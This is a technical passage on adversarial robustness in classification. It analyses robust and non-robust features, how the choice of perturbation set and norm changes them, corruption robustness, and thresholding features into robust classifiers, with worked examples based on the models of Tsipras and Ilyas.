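Accuracy and robustness can also conflict when only simple classifiers are considered. In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) attribute this explanation to Preetum Nakkiran, who found a problem where no linear classifier is both accurate and robust. They then allow any classifier and compare the one with the lowest corrupted-instance risk to the Bayes classifier. Within any bounded region, their decision boundaries are at most a constant times √ε apart, or a constant times ε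 if the Bayes boundary is smooth enough. These bounds require continuous class densities that cross cleanly at the Bayes boundary.

Morris and colleagues describe the result of Tsipras and colleagues as one about linear classifiers, but Theorem 2.1 has no such restriction. The two results are compatible for other reasons. The constants of Morris and colleagues depend on the distribution, so their bound is informative mainly when ε is small compared with the distances over which the class densities change. The weak coordinates have class means only 0.06 apart, and an attacker with radius 0.06 can erase and reverse that difference. At a radius of 0.01 the conflict nearly disappears, and the sign of the average is still right on 97.7% of attacked inputs. (The model also falls outside their assumptions, since x₁ takes only two values and has no density.)

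Their guarantee for finite data requires on the order of ε^(−Cd) samples, where d is the number of coordinates and C is between 3/2 and 3. For a 28 by 28 image and ε = 0.1, this exceeds 10^1,176. So even if a good robust classifier exists for a distribution, the theorem gives no practical assurance of finding it.

Learning from a finite sample can also create a trade-off. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) studies how small a learner can make its worst-case excess risk under attack, over a class of distributions, while keeping its ordinary excess risk below a set limit. In part of the range it analyses, raising that limit reduces the attack's contribution to the worst-case risk. This trade-off applies to a learner that doesn't know which distribution it faces, whereas Theorem 2.1 holds even for someone who knows D exactly.

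### Which features carry the trade-off?

Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, attributes the gap between ordinary and attacked performance to individual features. The derivation assumes an idealised attack that leaves every robust feature unchanged and reverses the sign of every non-robust one. For the correlation loss, the robust terms then cancel when one subtracts the ordinary loss from the loss under attack. The remaining increase is

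2 Σ w_f E[y f(x)], summed over the non-robust features only.

Under these assumptions, each non-robust feature contributes twice the product of its weight in the classifier and its usefulness, so it contributes nothing if either is zero.

The model of Tsipras and colleagues comes close to this ideal at ε = 0.06. Under attack, the usefulness of the average of the weak coordinates falls from 0.949 to −0.949, while that of x₁ falls by only 0.06. The reversal is exact only because ε equals 2η. An attack reduces a linear feature's usefulness in proportion to the radius, so at ε = 0.12 the average would lose 3.8, four times its original usefulness.

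Liu extends the formula to losses that change at most K times as fast as the score, and gives the bound 2K|Σ w_f E[y f(x)]|. The derivation is valid only if the absolute value is taken on each input before averaging, which gives a larger bound. The difference matters because a non-robust feature can have zero usefulness and still do damage. For the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin), suppose that on half of the inputs the robust features contribute 0 to the margin and a non-robust feature adds 1, while on the other half the robust features contribute 10 and the non-robust feature subtracts 1. The non-robust feature contributes zero on average, but reversing its sign raises the average loss from 0 to 1 because it supplied all of the margin on the first half of the inputs.

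Liu also gives a bound of the same form as Theorem 2.1 for quantum classifiers, with p replaced by f₀, the probability that a chosen feature has the sign of the label. However, Liu's perturbation only exchanges inputs within the same class. A perfect classifier would remain perfect after such an exchange, but the bound would put its robust accuracy at zero. The argument of Theorem 2.1 requires a perturbation that makes inputs from one class resemble inputs from the other.

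For general attacks, Liu conjectures that if a useful non-robust feature exists and a classifier has high standard accuracy, then the feature's usefulness and robust usefulness should set an upper limit on the classifier's robust accuracy. The case p = 1 contradicts any limit below 100%, since sgn(x₁) has 100% accuracy under attack even though the average of the weak coordinates is highly useful and non-robust. Liu's informal hypothesis is more plausible because it also requires the classifier's accuracy to rely heavily on non-robust features.

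### Values where no data fall

Usefulness depends only on the values of f on the support of D, which is roughly the set of inputs that D can produce. Robust usefulness also depends on the values of f at every point the attacker can reach from those inputs, including points outside the support. Two features can therefore agree on the whole support and still differ in robust usefulness.

For example, the coordinate x₁ takes only the values +1 and −1 on ordinary data. The functions x₁, sgn(x₁) and x₁³ are equal at both values, so they agree on every sample from D and all have usefulness 0.90. At ε = 0.06, the attacker can move x₁ from 1 to 0.94, where the functions differ. Their robust usefulness is 0.84 for x₁, 0.90 for sgn(x₁) and 0.73 for x₁³.

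These three features stay in the same category, but a less regular function can change it. Suppose that an input is a single number x that always equals its label, +1 or −1, with equal probability. Define two features:

- f(x) = sgn(x);
- g(x) = sgn(x), except that g(0.9) = −10 and g(−0.9) = 10.

Both f and g equal the label on all data, so each has usefulness 1. Against an attacker with radius 0.1, f has robust usefulness 1, but the attacker can move every positive input to 0.9 and every negative input to −0.9, which gives g robust usefulness −10. Thus f is robustly useful, and g is useful but non-robust. Making the spike at 0.9 larger would lower the robust usefulness of g without limit. A narrow continuous spike would have the same effect as the jump.

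A spike can make a feature non-robust even if the attacker can reach it from only a few inputs. Suppose positive inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, negative inputs mirror them, and the spikes are at 0.95 and −0.95. With a radius of 0.1, the attacker can reach a spike from only 5% of the inputs. If the spikes have height 10, robust usefulness is 0.45. If they have height 100, it falls to −4.05, so the feature is non-robust by definition even though it keeps the right sign on 95% of attacked inputs.

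A spike can even be inside the support. If g differs from f only at 1.5, g is as useful as f, because a uniformly distributed input equals 1.5 with probability zero. But the attacker can move any input between 1.4 and 1.6 to 1.5.

The spike in g and the average in the model of Tsipras and colleagues are non-robust for different reasons. When the attacker shifts the weak coordinates, the altered values look like ordinary data from the other class, and any accurate classifier has to treat them as such. The data do not require the spike in g, a value of −10 at 0.9, so a learner could remove it without losing any standard accuracy. The difference also affects whether an attack on one classifier works on another. Tsipras and colleagues note that classifiers trained on separate samples from their model all use the weak coordinates, so the same perturbations fool them. A spike that one network happened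 to learn need not appear in another, so an attack that exploits it may not work on both.

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that some adversarial examples may not exploit non-robust features of the data. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and describes them as irregular blind spots of a particular trained model. Under the formal definition, g is still a useful non-robust feature. Knowing only whether usefulness and robust usefulness are positive isn't enough to distinguish a fragile pattern in the data from an accident in how a function behaves between data points.

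## Why do the categories depend on the set of allowed perturbations?

The perturbation set Δ appears in the definition of robust usefulness but not in the definition of usefulness. Changing Δ can therefore turn a robustly useful feature into a non-robust one, even if the data and the feature stay the same.

### Larger sets can only lower robust usefulness

Suppose one attacker may use any perturbation in Δ(x), and a second may use any perturbation in a larger set Δ′(x) that contains Δ(x) for every x. The second attacker can do anything the first can do, so for every pair (x, y)

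inf over δ in Δ′(x) of y f(x + δ) ≤ inf over δ in Δ(x) of y f(x + δ).

Averaging both sides over D preserves the inequality, so the robust usefulness of f against Δ′ is at most its robust usefulness against Δ. Enlarging the set can make a robustly useful feature non-robust, but it cannot make a non-robust feature robustly useful.

An attacker who can choose between two perturbation sets may do more damage than either set allows alone. For example, suppose y f(x) = 1 on every input. One set lets the attacker lower this to −0.5 on half of the inputs, and the other set lets the attacker do so on the remaining half. Robust usefulness is (1 − 0.5)/2 = 0.25 against either set alone, but −0.5 against an attacker who can use both.

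### The same two features under three norms

The artificial data of Tsipras and colleagues, with p = 0.95, η = 0.03 and 10,000 weak coordinates, show how much the norm matters. The critical radius of a linear feature is E[y a·x] divided by the dual norm of its weight vector a. For x₁, the numerator is 0.9 and every norm of the weight vector is 1. For the average of the weak coordinates, the numerator is 0.03. The weight vector of this average has 10,000 entries of 0.0001, so its ℓ1 norm is 1, its ℓ2 norm 0.01 and its ℓ∞ norm 0.0001.

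| Attacker's ball | Critical radius of the average | Critical radius of x₁ | Robust usefulness of the average at radius 1.5 | The same for x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 300 | 0.9 | 0.944 | −0.6 |
| ℓ2 | 3 | 0.9 | 0.474 | −0.6 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.03 | 0.9 | −46.5 | −0.6 |

The three balls are nested at a fixed radius, so robust usefulness can't rise from one row to the next.

The ℓ∞ attacker with radius 0.06 makes the average non-robust but not x₁, while an ℓ2 attacker with radius 1.5 makes x₁ non-robust but not the average. Monotonicity doesn't rule this out because neither ball contains the other. Changing every weak coordinate by 0.06 gives a perturbation of ℓ2 length 6, which is outside the ℓ2 ball. Changing a single coordinate by 1.5 is allowed in the ℓ2 ball but is outside the ℓ∞ ball.

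The dual norms explain the swap. An ℓ∞ attacker can use the full radius on every coordinate at once, but an ℓ2 attacker has to divide a limited length among them. If the ℓ2 attacker changes all 10,000 coordinates equally with a total length of 1.5, each changes by only 0.015, half the class mean of 0.03. The average therefore still has the correct sign on 93.3% of attacked inputs. The same attacker can reverse the sign of x₁ every time, because that requires changing only one coordinate by just over 1.

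Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, used this model to compare an ℓ∞ attacker of radius 2η with an ℓ1 attacker of radius 2. They proved that any classifier's error rates under the two attacks average at least 1/2, so no classifier does better than chance against both. A classifier that always predicts +1 already achieves an average of 1/2.

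Suppose the ℓ∞ attacker uses the attack from the proof of Theorem 2.1, which reverses only the weak coordinates, and the ℓ1 attacker uses its entire radius to reverse x₁. Inputs with label +1 under the ℓ∞ attack then have the same distribution as inputs with label −1 under the ℓ1 attack. In both cases, x₁ = +1 with probability p and the weak coordinates are centred at −η. Any prediction a classifier makes on such an input is therefore wrong for one of the two labels.

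The same argument applies to features. For any feature f, the average of y f under one of these attacks is the negative of its average under the other, so at least one of the two averages is zero or negative. An attacker who can choose between the two balls can use the attack with the lower average, so no feature of these data is robustly useful against the union of the balls.

Δ can also be a set of spatial transformations rather than a norm ball. Tramèr and Boneh arrange the coordinates in a grid, like the pixels of an image, and let the attacker rotate or shift it slightly. Because the weak coordinates all have the same distribution, the only important effect is that x₁ moves to one of N positions. With shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction, N is 49. A classifier can ignore all N positions and average the other coordinates, but this leaves it vulnerable to the ℓ∞ attacker. If it relies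 on x₁ instead, the spatial attacker can hide x₁ among the weak coordinates. After making x₁ normally distributed around y, Tramèr and Boneh show that a classifier's average error against the ℓ∞ and spatial attackers is at least 1/2 minus a term of order 1/√N.

Combining two kinds of perturbation can strengthen an attack further, but it doesn't always. Against a linear classifier, splitting a budget between an ℓ∞ and an ℓ1 perturbation is no better than using the more effective one alone, because each perturbation's effect on the score is proportional to its share of the budget. But combining ℓ∞ noise with a small rotation or shift can beat either attack alone, even against a linear classifier.

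Tramèr and Boneh (2019) found a similar, though usually milder, conflict in real images. On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, training one network against several attacks usually added 5 to 10 percentage points of error compared with training a separate network against each. One network trained on digits against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks reached only about 50% robust accuracy. They attributed part of this failure to the attacks used in training, which missed some perturbations that fooled the network, so the result doesn't reflect conflict between features alone.

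The norm also determines which representations are stable. *Adversarially Robust Low Dimensional Representations* (Awasthi, Chatziafratis and colleagues, 2019) studies projections of n-dimensional data onto a subspace and the maximum ℓ2 distance an attacker can move the projected point. For an ℓ2 attacker, this distance equals the attack radius, whichever subspace the learner chooses. For an ℓ∞ attacker, it is between 1 and √n times the radius, depending on the subspace. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, this factor is 1 for a projection onto x₁ and 100 for one onto the direction of the average.

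For CIFAR-10, Awasthi and colleagues described each colour channel by 1,024 cosine coefficients. They found 200-dimensional subspaces that preserved more than 99% of the signal with factors between 19 and 21, compared with a maximum of 32. These results measure only stability, since the projections don't depend on the labels.

### Two distances in a Gaussian model

Ilyas and colleagues analyse a model in which the data define one distance and the attacker uses another. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input x is normally distributed with mean yμ* and covariance matrix Σ*. The learner chooses a mean μ and a covariance Σ to maximise the likelihood of the data, and predicts sgn(xᵀΣ⁻¹μ). With unlimited data and no attacker, the learner finds μ* and Σ* exactly.

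The distance that the data define is the Mahalanobis distance. Between x and the mean of its class it is

√((x − yμ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − yμ)).

Mahalanobis distance measures how far x is from the mean relative to how much the data vary in that direction. Suppose two uncorrelated coordinates have variances 1.5 and 0.5, so Σ = diag(1.5, 0.5). A step of ℓ2 length 1 has Mahalanobis length 1/√1.5 ≈ 0.82 along the first coordinate and 1/√0.5 ≈ 1.41 along the second.

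Theorem 1 considers an attacker who pays a price for the size of the perturbation instead of obeying a fixed limit. As printed, the attacker maximises the loss minus C‖δ‖₂. This can't be the intended problem, because the loss grows with the square of δ, so the attacker could make the difference infinite. The derivation in the appendix uses the squared norm. It also leaves out the factor 1/2 in the Gaussian log-likelihood. With both corrections, the attacker maximises

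(x + δ − yμ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x + δ − yμ) − C‖δ‖₂².

If C is greater than 1 divided by the smallest eigenvalue of Σ*, the attack on the learned model raises the average squared Mahalanobis distance by

tr[(I + (CΣ* − I)⁻¹)²] − d,

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries and d is the number of coordinates. The increase in the actual negative log-likelihood is half as large.

For uncorrelated coordinates, a coordinate with variance σ contributes (Cσ/(Cσ − 1))² − 1. Let C = 4.

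| Σ* | Contribution of the first coordinate | Contribution of the second | Total increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| diag(1, 1) | 0.78 | 0.78 | 1.56 |
| diag(1.5, 0.5) | 0.44 | 3.00 | 3.44 |

Both matrices have trace 2, so the total variance is the same. The second dataset is more vulnerable because a small perturbation along its low-variance coordinate is large relative to the spread of the data in that direction. By Theorem 1, the increase for a fixed trace is smallest when Σ* is a multiple of the identity. The Mahalanobis distance is then proportional to the ℓ2 distance, so perturbations with the same ℓ2 norm have the same Mahalanobis length in every direction.

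Changing the attacker instead of the data can remove the mismatch. If the penalty on δ were C times its squared Mahalanobis length, the increase would be 1.56 for both datasets.

The definitions given by Ilyas and colleagues don't support their claim that this mismatch corresponds precisely to the existence of non-robust features. Under an ℓ2 attack, the critical radius of a coordinate in this model is the absolute value of its mean, whatever its variance, but the formula in Theorem 1 doesn't contain μ*. The attack it describes pushes each input away from the mean of its own class, not towards the other class, so it measures how badly the fitted distribution describes attacked inputs rather than how often the classifier errs.

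The mismatch affects which linear score is most accurate. For Σ* = diag(1.5, 0.5) and μ* = (1.5, 0.5), the Bayes classifier uses the weights Σ*⁻¹μ* = (1, 1), while the linear score with the largest ℓ2 critical radius uses the weights μ*.

| Weights | ℓ2 critical radius | Accuracy | Accuracy under ℓ2 attack of radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.41 | 92.1% | 66.1% |
| (1.5, 0.5) | 1.58 | 90.9% | 68.8% |

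The Bayes classifier gives the second coordinate more weight because its low variance means it predicts the label reliably. However, the class means are close together along this coordinate, so an ℓ2 attacker can exploit the extra weight. If both variances were 1, the two sets of weights would be the same and there would be no trade-off.

### What robust training learns

Theorem 2 describes what happens when the learner maximises the likelihood under attack. For small enough ε, the learned mean is still μ*, but the learned covariance becomes

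Σ_r = ½Σ* + (1/λ)I + √((1/λ)Σ* + ¼Σ*²),

where λ falls as ε rises. When λ is very large, Σ_r is close to Σ*. As λ falls, the terms containing 1/λ become more important and Σ_r moves towards a multiple of the identity. The proof concerns a slightly different attacker, who chooses one linear rule for all inputs and must respect the budget only on average. It also restricts the learner to diagonal covariances. Ilyas and colleagues argue that the difference between the attackers disappears as the number of coordinates grows.

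For Σ* = diag(1.5, 0.5) and λ = 4 (ε of about 0.31), the learned variances are 1.97 and 0.93, increases of 31% and 87%, so their ratio falls from 3 to 2.1. With μ* = (1.5, 0.5), the classifier's weights change from (1, 1) to (0.76, 0.54). Robust training makes the classifier rely less on the second coordinate, although it is just as useful as before on ordinary data.

Theorem 3 concerns the gradient of the classifier's score, the direction in which the score rises fastest. For a linear score, this is the weight vector. Standard training can leave it at a large angle to the line between the two class means. Under Theorem 3, the largest possible angle over all choices of μ* is smaller after robust training. In the example, this maximum falls from 30° to 21°, and the angle for the mean (1.5, 0.5) falls from 27° to 17°. Ilyas and colleagues offer this as an explanation for why the gradients of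 adversarially trained image classifiers look more meaningful to people, as Tsipras and colleagues observed.

All three theorems are specific to the ℓ2 norm. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that adversarial training acts as a prior, a preference that the learner brings to the data. Training against an ℓ2 attacker discourages features whose geometry differs from ℓ2, and an attacker with a different norm would impose a different preference.

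### Who chooses Δ?

The researcher has to choose the perturbation set because the data don't determine it. Tsipras and colleagues treat perturbations within a small norm ball as changes that should make no difference to a person. Ilyas and colleagues call the notion of robustness "human-specified" and describe adversarial examples as a human phenomenon. In their view, a feature is brittle only relative to a notion of similarity that people selected.

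The radius is also partly a matter of convention. Mouton and colleagues note that 4/255 is a common choice for images. A feature with a critical radius of 3/255 would be non-robust at 4/255 but robustly useful at 2/255, although few people could see a perturbation of either size.

Norm balls are a crude substitute for human judgement. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) shows four altered versions of a photograph of rose hips, each at the very large ℓ∞ distance of 240/255 from the original. Three, made with noise, motion blur and a change in saturation, still show rose hips, but the fourth shows something else. Because all four are the same distance from the original, any ℓ∞ ball centred on it contains either all of them or none. Perturbations that change the true label also cause problems for definitions of adversarial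 risk.

Muthukumar and colleagues propose a perturbation set that depends on the input and the direction of the change. A direction is unsafe at x if moving far enough along it changes the true label. For each unsafe direction, they divide the distance a perturbation moves x along that direction by the distance to the nearest label change in that direction. The perturbation's threat is the largest of these ratios. For example, if the label changes after a distance of 2 in the only unsafe direction, a step of 0.5 in that direction has threat 0.25, and a step at right angles to it has threat 0. Δ(x) contains every perturbation whose threat is below a chosen limit.

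Nobody knows the true class boundaries of photographs, so Muthukumar and colleagues estimate the unsafe directions from training images of other classes. This makes the perturbation set Δ depend on the data. A new data distribution could then change a feature's category in two ways, by changing the averages in the definitions and by changing Δ.

Another approach measures similarity with a neural network trained on human judgements. Muthukumar and colleagues point out that such measures are also vulnerable to adversarial attack. They found that their own measure distinguished safe from unsafe changes about as well as DreamSim, a leading measure of this kind. Someone still has to set the limit with either approach. Practitioners can also adjust Muthukumar and colleagues' measure for the task, for instance by giving more weight to certain regions of an image.

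### Blur, fog and other natural corruptions

Most images that a classifier receives have no attacker behind them, but many are blurred, noisy or foggy. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, measure robustness to such changes as

E over corruptions c of P[C(c(x)) = y],

the average accuracy over corruptions, ideally weighted by how often they occur. Their test set, ImageNet-C, applies 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity to ordinary photographs.

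Monotonicity no longer holds when an average replaces the worst case, because adding a mild corruption to the list can raise the average. If a feature's usefulness is 0.2 in fog and 0.8 after slight brightening, adding the brightened images raises the average from 0.2 to 0.5. The worst case cannot rise this way, because an attacker who could choose between the two would choose whichever did more damage.

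More importantly, a corruption, unlike an adversarial perturbation, doesn't depend on the label. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, a corruption that adds 0.06 to every coordinate raises the average of the weak coordinates by the same amount for both classes. Since the labels are balanced, E[y f(x)] stays at 0.949. An ℓ∞ attacker with the same radius reduces it to −0.949 by shifting the weak coordinates down when y = 1 and up when y = −1. Random noise that is independent of the label also leaves E[y f(x)] unchanged when f is linear.

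However, a feature can remain useful even when its sign no longer predicts the class well. After the uniform brightening, nearly every input has a positive average, so the sign of the average is right on only about half of the inputs. The feature still separates the classes just as well, but the threshold at zero is in the wrong place. Independent noise of standard deviation 0.06 in each coordinate lowers the accuracy only from 99.87% to 99.86%.

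Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Suppress and Diversify*, give a definition of robust features specifically for natural corruptions. Let P(x) be the output of one unit in a network and h a corruption such as fog. The unit is γ-robust for h if

E[D(P(x), P(h(x)))] < γ,

where D measures how much the output changes. In their experiments D is the size of the change in the output divided by the size of the change in the image.

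Yang and colleagues' definition doesn't use labels, so a robust feature needn't be useful. For example, a unit that gives the same output for every image is robust for every γ > 0. A smaller γ makes this definition stricter, whereas the definition of Ilyas and colleagues becomes stricter with a larger γ. The two definitions can disagree about the same feature. When both features are scaled to have variance 1, uniform brightening moves the average of the weak coordinates 32 times as far as it moves x₁. With a suitable γ, Yang and colleagues would therefore call x₁ robust and the average non-robust, even though brightening doesn't reduce the usefulness of either.

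Yang and colleagues found that in ResNet-18, an image-recognition network, the share of robust features falls from the early layers to the later ones, under both random noise and fog. They then ranked the units in the first stage by robustness, switched off either the more robust or the less robust half, and fitted a new linear classifier on uncorrupted images. Accuracy fell less under corruption when the more robust half remained. However, a small drop doesn't necessarily mean high accuracy under corruption, because the network may have been less accurate to begin with.

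*A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) presents evidence that networks can become more resistant to adversarial perturbations without becoming more resistant to common corruptions. Small norm balls exclude many of these corruptions because fog or blur can change pixels by far more than 4/255.

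## Does a robustly useful feature give a robust classifier?

Robust usefulness averages the values of a feature, while robust accuracy measures how often a classifier is right. An attacker who can change a few values by a large amount may greatly lower the average but hardly affect the accuracy. The gap depends on how widely the feature's values vary, and it disappears when the feature has only two values.

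### Features with two values

Suppose f takes only the values +1 and −1, so that f is itself a classifier. Then y f(x) is 1 when f is right and −1 when it is wrong, which gives

E[y f(x)] = 1 − 2 × standard risk.

Under attack, the lowest value of y f(x + δ) is −1 if some allowed change makes f wrong, and 1 otherwise. Therefore

robust usefulness = 1 − 2 × corrupted-instance risk.

A feature of this kind is robustly useful exactly when its robust accuracy is above 1/2. In the data of Tsipras and colleagues, for example, sgn(x₁) matches the label 95% of the time with or without the attack, so its usefulness and robust usefulness are both 1 − 2 × 0.05 = 0.90.

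A two-valued function that doesn't predict both labels equally often still needs centring and scaling. This doesn't change the sign of its usefulness or robust usefulness if the two labels are equally common, which we assume from here on unless stated otherwise.

### Choosing a threshold

To turn a feature with many values into a classifier, one can choose a threshold t and predict +1 when f(x) > t and −1 otherwise. Let f_low(x) and f_up(x) be the lowest and highest values of f that the attacker can produce from x. The attacker lowers f when the label is +1 and raises it when the label is −1, so

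robust usefulness = ½E[f_low | y = +1] − ½E[f_up | y = −1].

One can rewrite this difference in terms of thresholds. For any two numbers u and v, count +1 for each t that only u exceeds and −1 for each t that only v exceeds. Integrating this count over all t gives u − v. Applying this to f_low and f_up and averaging gives

robust usefulness = ½ ∫ (P[f_low > t | +1] − P[f_up > t | −1]) dt.

The classifier with threshold t withstands the attack on a positive input if f_low > t, and on a negative input if f_up ≤ t. Its robust accuracy A(t) is therefore

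A(t) = ½P[f_low > t | +1] + ½(1 − P[f_up > t | −1]),

apart from ties at f_low = t, which don't affect the integral. Comparing the two formulas gives

robust usefulness = ∫ (A(t) − ½) dt.

Robust usefulness is the area between the curve A(t) and the line at 1/2, with area below the line counted as negative. If the total is positive, the curve must be above 1/2 somewhere, so any robustly useful feature gives a classifier that is more accurate than guessing under attack.

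How much better than guessing depends on the range of f. Suppose |f| ≤ B at every point the attacker can reach. A threshold outside the interval from −B to B gives the same prediction for every input and adds nothing to the area. The whole area γ then lies above an interval of length 2B, where A(t) averages ½ + γ/(2B). At least one threshold does as well as this average:

best robust accuracy ≥ ½ + γ/(2B).

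No better bound holds in general. Let y f(x) be 10 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise, and suppose the attacker can't change f. The feature has variance 1 and robust usefulness 0.1. Its best threshold gives an accuracy of 50.5%, which is exactly ½ + 0.1/20.

The bound also holds when one label is more common, but it is then less informative. If 90% of the labels are +1, always predicting +1 already gives a robust accuracy of 90%.

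*The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* (Bungert, García Trillos and Murray, 2021) contains a published form of the threshold argument. It shows that, for any function u with values between 0 and 1 and labels 0 and 1, the average worst-case value of |u − label| equals the corrupted-instance risk averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1. If f = 2u − 1, both equal (1 − robust usefulness of f)/2, so this result extends the identity for two-valued features to every function with values between −1 and 1.

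Bungert and colleagues used this result to prove, under mild conditions, that some classifier attains the lowest possible corrupted-instance risk. They took a sequence of classifiers whose risks approach the minimum. The limit may have values between 0 and 1, in which case it isn't a classifier. But thresholding it gives classifiers whose average risk over thresholds is no higher than the minimum. No classifier can have a risk below the minimum, so almost every threshold gives one that attains it.

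### Why zero can be the wrong threshold

The threshold argument guarantees that a good threshold exists, but zero may not be a good threshold. Suppose y f(x) is 3 with probability 0.1 and −0.1 otherwise, for each label, and that the attacker can't change f(x). The robust usefulness is 0.3 − 0.09 = 0.21, or 0.22 after scaling f to variance 1, but sgn(f) is right only 10% of the time.

| Threshold t | Accuracy | Contribution to robust usefulness |
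|---|---|---|
| −3 to −0.1 | 55% | 2.9 × 0.05 = 0.145 |
| −0.1 to 0.1 | 10% | 0.2 × (−0.40) = −0.080 |
| 0.1 to 3 | 55% | 2.9 × 0.05 = 0.145 |

With a threshold of 1, the classifier is right on every negative input and on the 10% of positive inputs where f = 3, so its accuracy is 55%. The bound guarantees 53.5%.

A weaker guarantee holds for zero. If |f| ≤ B at all reachable points, then B minus the lowest reachable value of y f is never negative, and its average is B − γ. Whenever an attack on sgn(f) succeeds, this quantity is at least B. Attacks therefore succeed on at most a fraction (B − γ)/B of inputs, and

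robust accuracy of sgn(f) ≥ γ/B.

This guarantees better than guessing only if γ is more than half of B. In the example it guarantees just 7%.

A threshold may also be a poor way to use the feature. The value −0.1 occurs only when the label is +1, so a classifier that predicts +1 when f is 3 or −0.1, and −1 otherwise, is always right. Under the definition for representations, which allows any function of the features, a representation containing only f has robust usefulness 1.

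### A robust classifier from a non-robust feature

The converse of the threshold argument is false, as the features with rare spikes already showed. In a simpler version of that example, f(x) = y on all data, and from 10% of inputs the attacker can reach a point where f is −20y. Everywhere else within reach, f still equals y. The robust usefulness is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−20) = −1.1,

so f is useful but non-robust. Yet sgn(f) has 90% robust accuracy.

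| Threshold t | Robust accuracy | Contribution to robust usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| −20 to −1 | 45% | 19 × (−0.05) = −0.95 |
| −1 to 1 | 90% | 2 × 0.40 = 0.80 |
| 1 to 20 | 45% | 19 × (−0.05) = −0.95 |

A threshold of 10 would misclassify every positive input even without an attack, so nobody would choose it for this feature. But such thresholds cover a wide range, and together they outweigh the good ones.

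Clipping f to [−1, 1] replaces every value above 1 with 1 and every value below −1 with −1. This doesn't change f on the data, so the clipped feature still has mean 0, variance 1 and usefulness 1. It also has the same sign as f everywhere, but its robust usefulness is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so it is robustly useful.

Applying a strictly increasing function to f can have the same effect. If the function leaves values between −1 and 1 unchanged and shrinks any excess beyond that range to a tenth, −20 becomes −2.9 and the robust usefulness is 0.9 − 0.29 = 0.61. The function preserves the order of the values, so thresholding the new feature gives the same classifiers, though the threshold values may differ.

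In general, an increasing rescaling stretches some ranges of thresholds and shrinks others, without changing the robust accuracy A(t) at corresponding thresholds. It can change the feature's category if A(t) is above 1/2 at some thresholds and below 1/2 at others. No increasing rescaling can make the average of the weak coordinates in the model of Tsipras and colleagues robustly useful at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.06, because the attack exchanges the distributions of the two classes and so puts A(t) below 1/2 at every threshold.

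A problem has a robustly useful feature exactly when it has a classifier with robust accuracy above 1/2. A suitable threshold turns the feature into such a classifier, and such a classifier is a robustly useful feature once centred and scaled.

Definitions based on stability handle rare, extreme values differently. Garg and colleagues limit the probability that an attacker can change f by δ or more, so the size of a change beyond δ doesn't matter. Call this probability s. If y f(x) ≥ δ and the attacker can only change f by less than δ, the sign stays right. Hence

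robust accuracy of sgn(f) ≥ P[y f(x) ≥ δ] − s.

For the feature with value −20y and δ = 1, this gives 100% − 10% = 90%, the true robust accuracy. The definition in *Weakly Supervised Contrastive Adversarial Training for Learning Robust Features from Semi-supervised Data* (2025) covers both terms by requiring a robust feature to be predictive and nearly invariant under perturbation.

### Combining robust features

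A classifier usually takes a weighted sum of many features. If every feature in the sum is robustly useful and no weight is negative, then the sum is robustly useful too. As in the bound for adversarial training, a single perturbation can't do more damage to the sum than choosing the worst perturbation for each feature separately. The robust usefulness of the sum is therefore at least Σ w_f γ_f, where w_f is the weight of feature f and γ_f is its robust usefulness. Each feature has variance 1, so the standard deviation of the sum is at most Σ w_f. After scaling the sum to variance 1, its robust usefulness is at least the weighted average of the γ_f.

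The robust usefulness of a sum of features can be much higher than that of each feature alone, because independent errors partly cancel. In the seven-coordinate example of Wang and colleagues, each of the three large coordinates has robust usefulness 0.58 at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.02. Their sum has robust usefulness 3 × 0.58 = 1.74 and standard deviation 2.27, so scaling it to unit variance gives a robust usefulness of 1.74/2.27 = 0.77.

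This property can fail when some weights are negative. Let m be the average of the weak coordinates in the model of Tsipras and colleagues, scaled to variance 1. At a radius of 0.06, x₁ has robust usefulness 0.84 and m has −0.949. The combination 3x₁ + m is robustly useful, since its robust usefulness before scaling is 3 × 0.84 − 0.949 = 1.57. Subtracting 3x₁, which is also robustly useful, leaves m, which is not robustly useful.

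The same example shows that a robustly useful combination can contain a non-robust feature. A combination can even be robustly useful when none of its features is robustly useful alone, because the attacker must use the same perturbation against all of them. In an experiment by Tsipras and colleagues, however, a robust classifier gave no weight to features whose correlation with the label was below a threshold set by the attacker's radius.

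In a deep network, the stability of the penultimate-layer activations φ(x) limits the damage to the score w·φ(x). Suppose that moving x by an ℓ2 distance of ε moves φ(x) by at most Lε. The score then changes by at most Lε‖w‖₂, so before scaling

robust usefulness of the score ≥ E[y w·φ(x)] − Lε‖w‖₂.

*On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks* (2022) proves related bounds on the robustness of a linear predictor in terms of the robustness of its representation. The bound above can be very loose because L describes the most fragile direction anywhere in the input space.

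*Robust Feature Inference* (Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar bound to defend trained networks. The method splits the representation into uncorrelated directions, scores each one, and restricts the final weights to the highest-scoring directions. The score of a direction u is λ(w·u)², where λ measures how much the representation varies along u. Singh and colleagues call this a robustness score, but it has no term for the attack. Their lower bound penalises every projection equally, so maximising it selects the directions that contribute most to usefulness. They report consistent gains in robustness on several image datasets, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but the bound doesn't show that the discarded directions are easier to attack.

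### Correlation, margins and training losses

The correlation loss is the negative of the average margin. When the two labels are equally common, the bias b adds b E[y] = 0 to the average margin, so minimising the loss does not determine the threshold. Ilyas and colleagues write that a linear classifier trained on useful features can generalise non-trivially. The threshold argument supports this if the classifier has a suitable bias, but with b = 0 the feature that is right 10% of the time is a counterexample.

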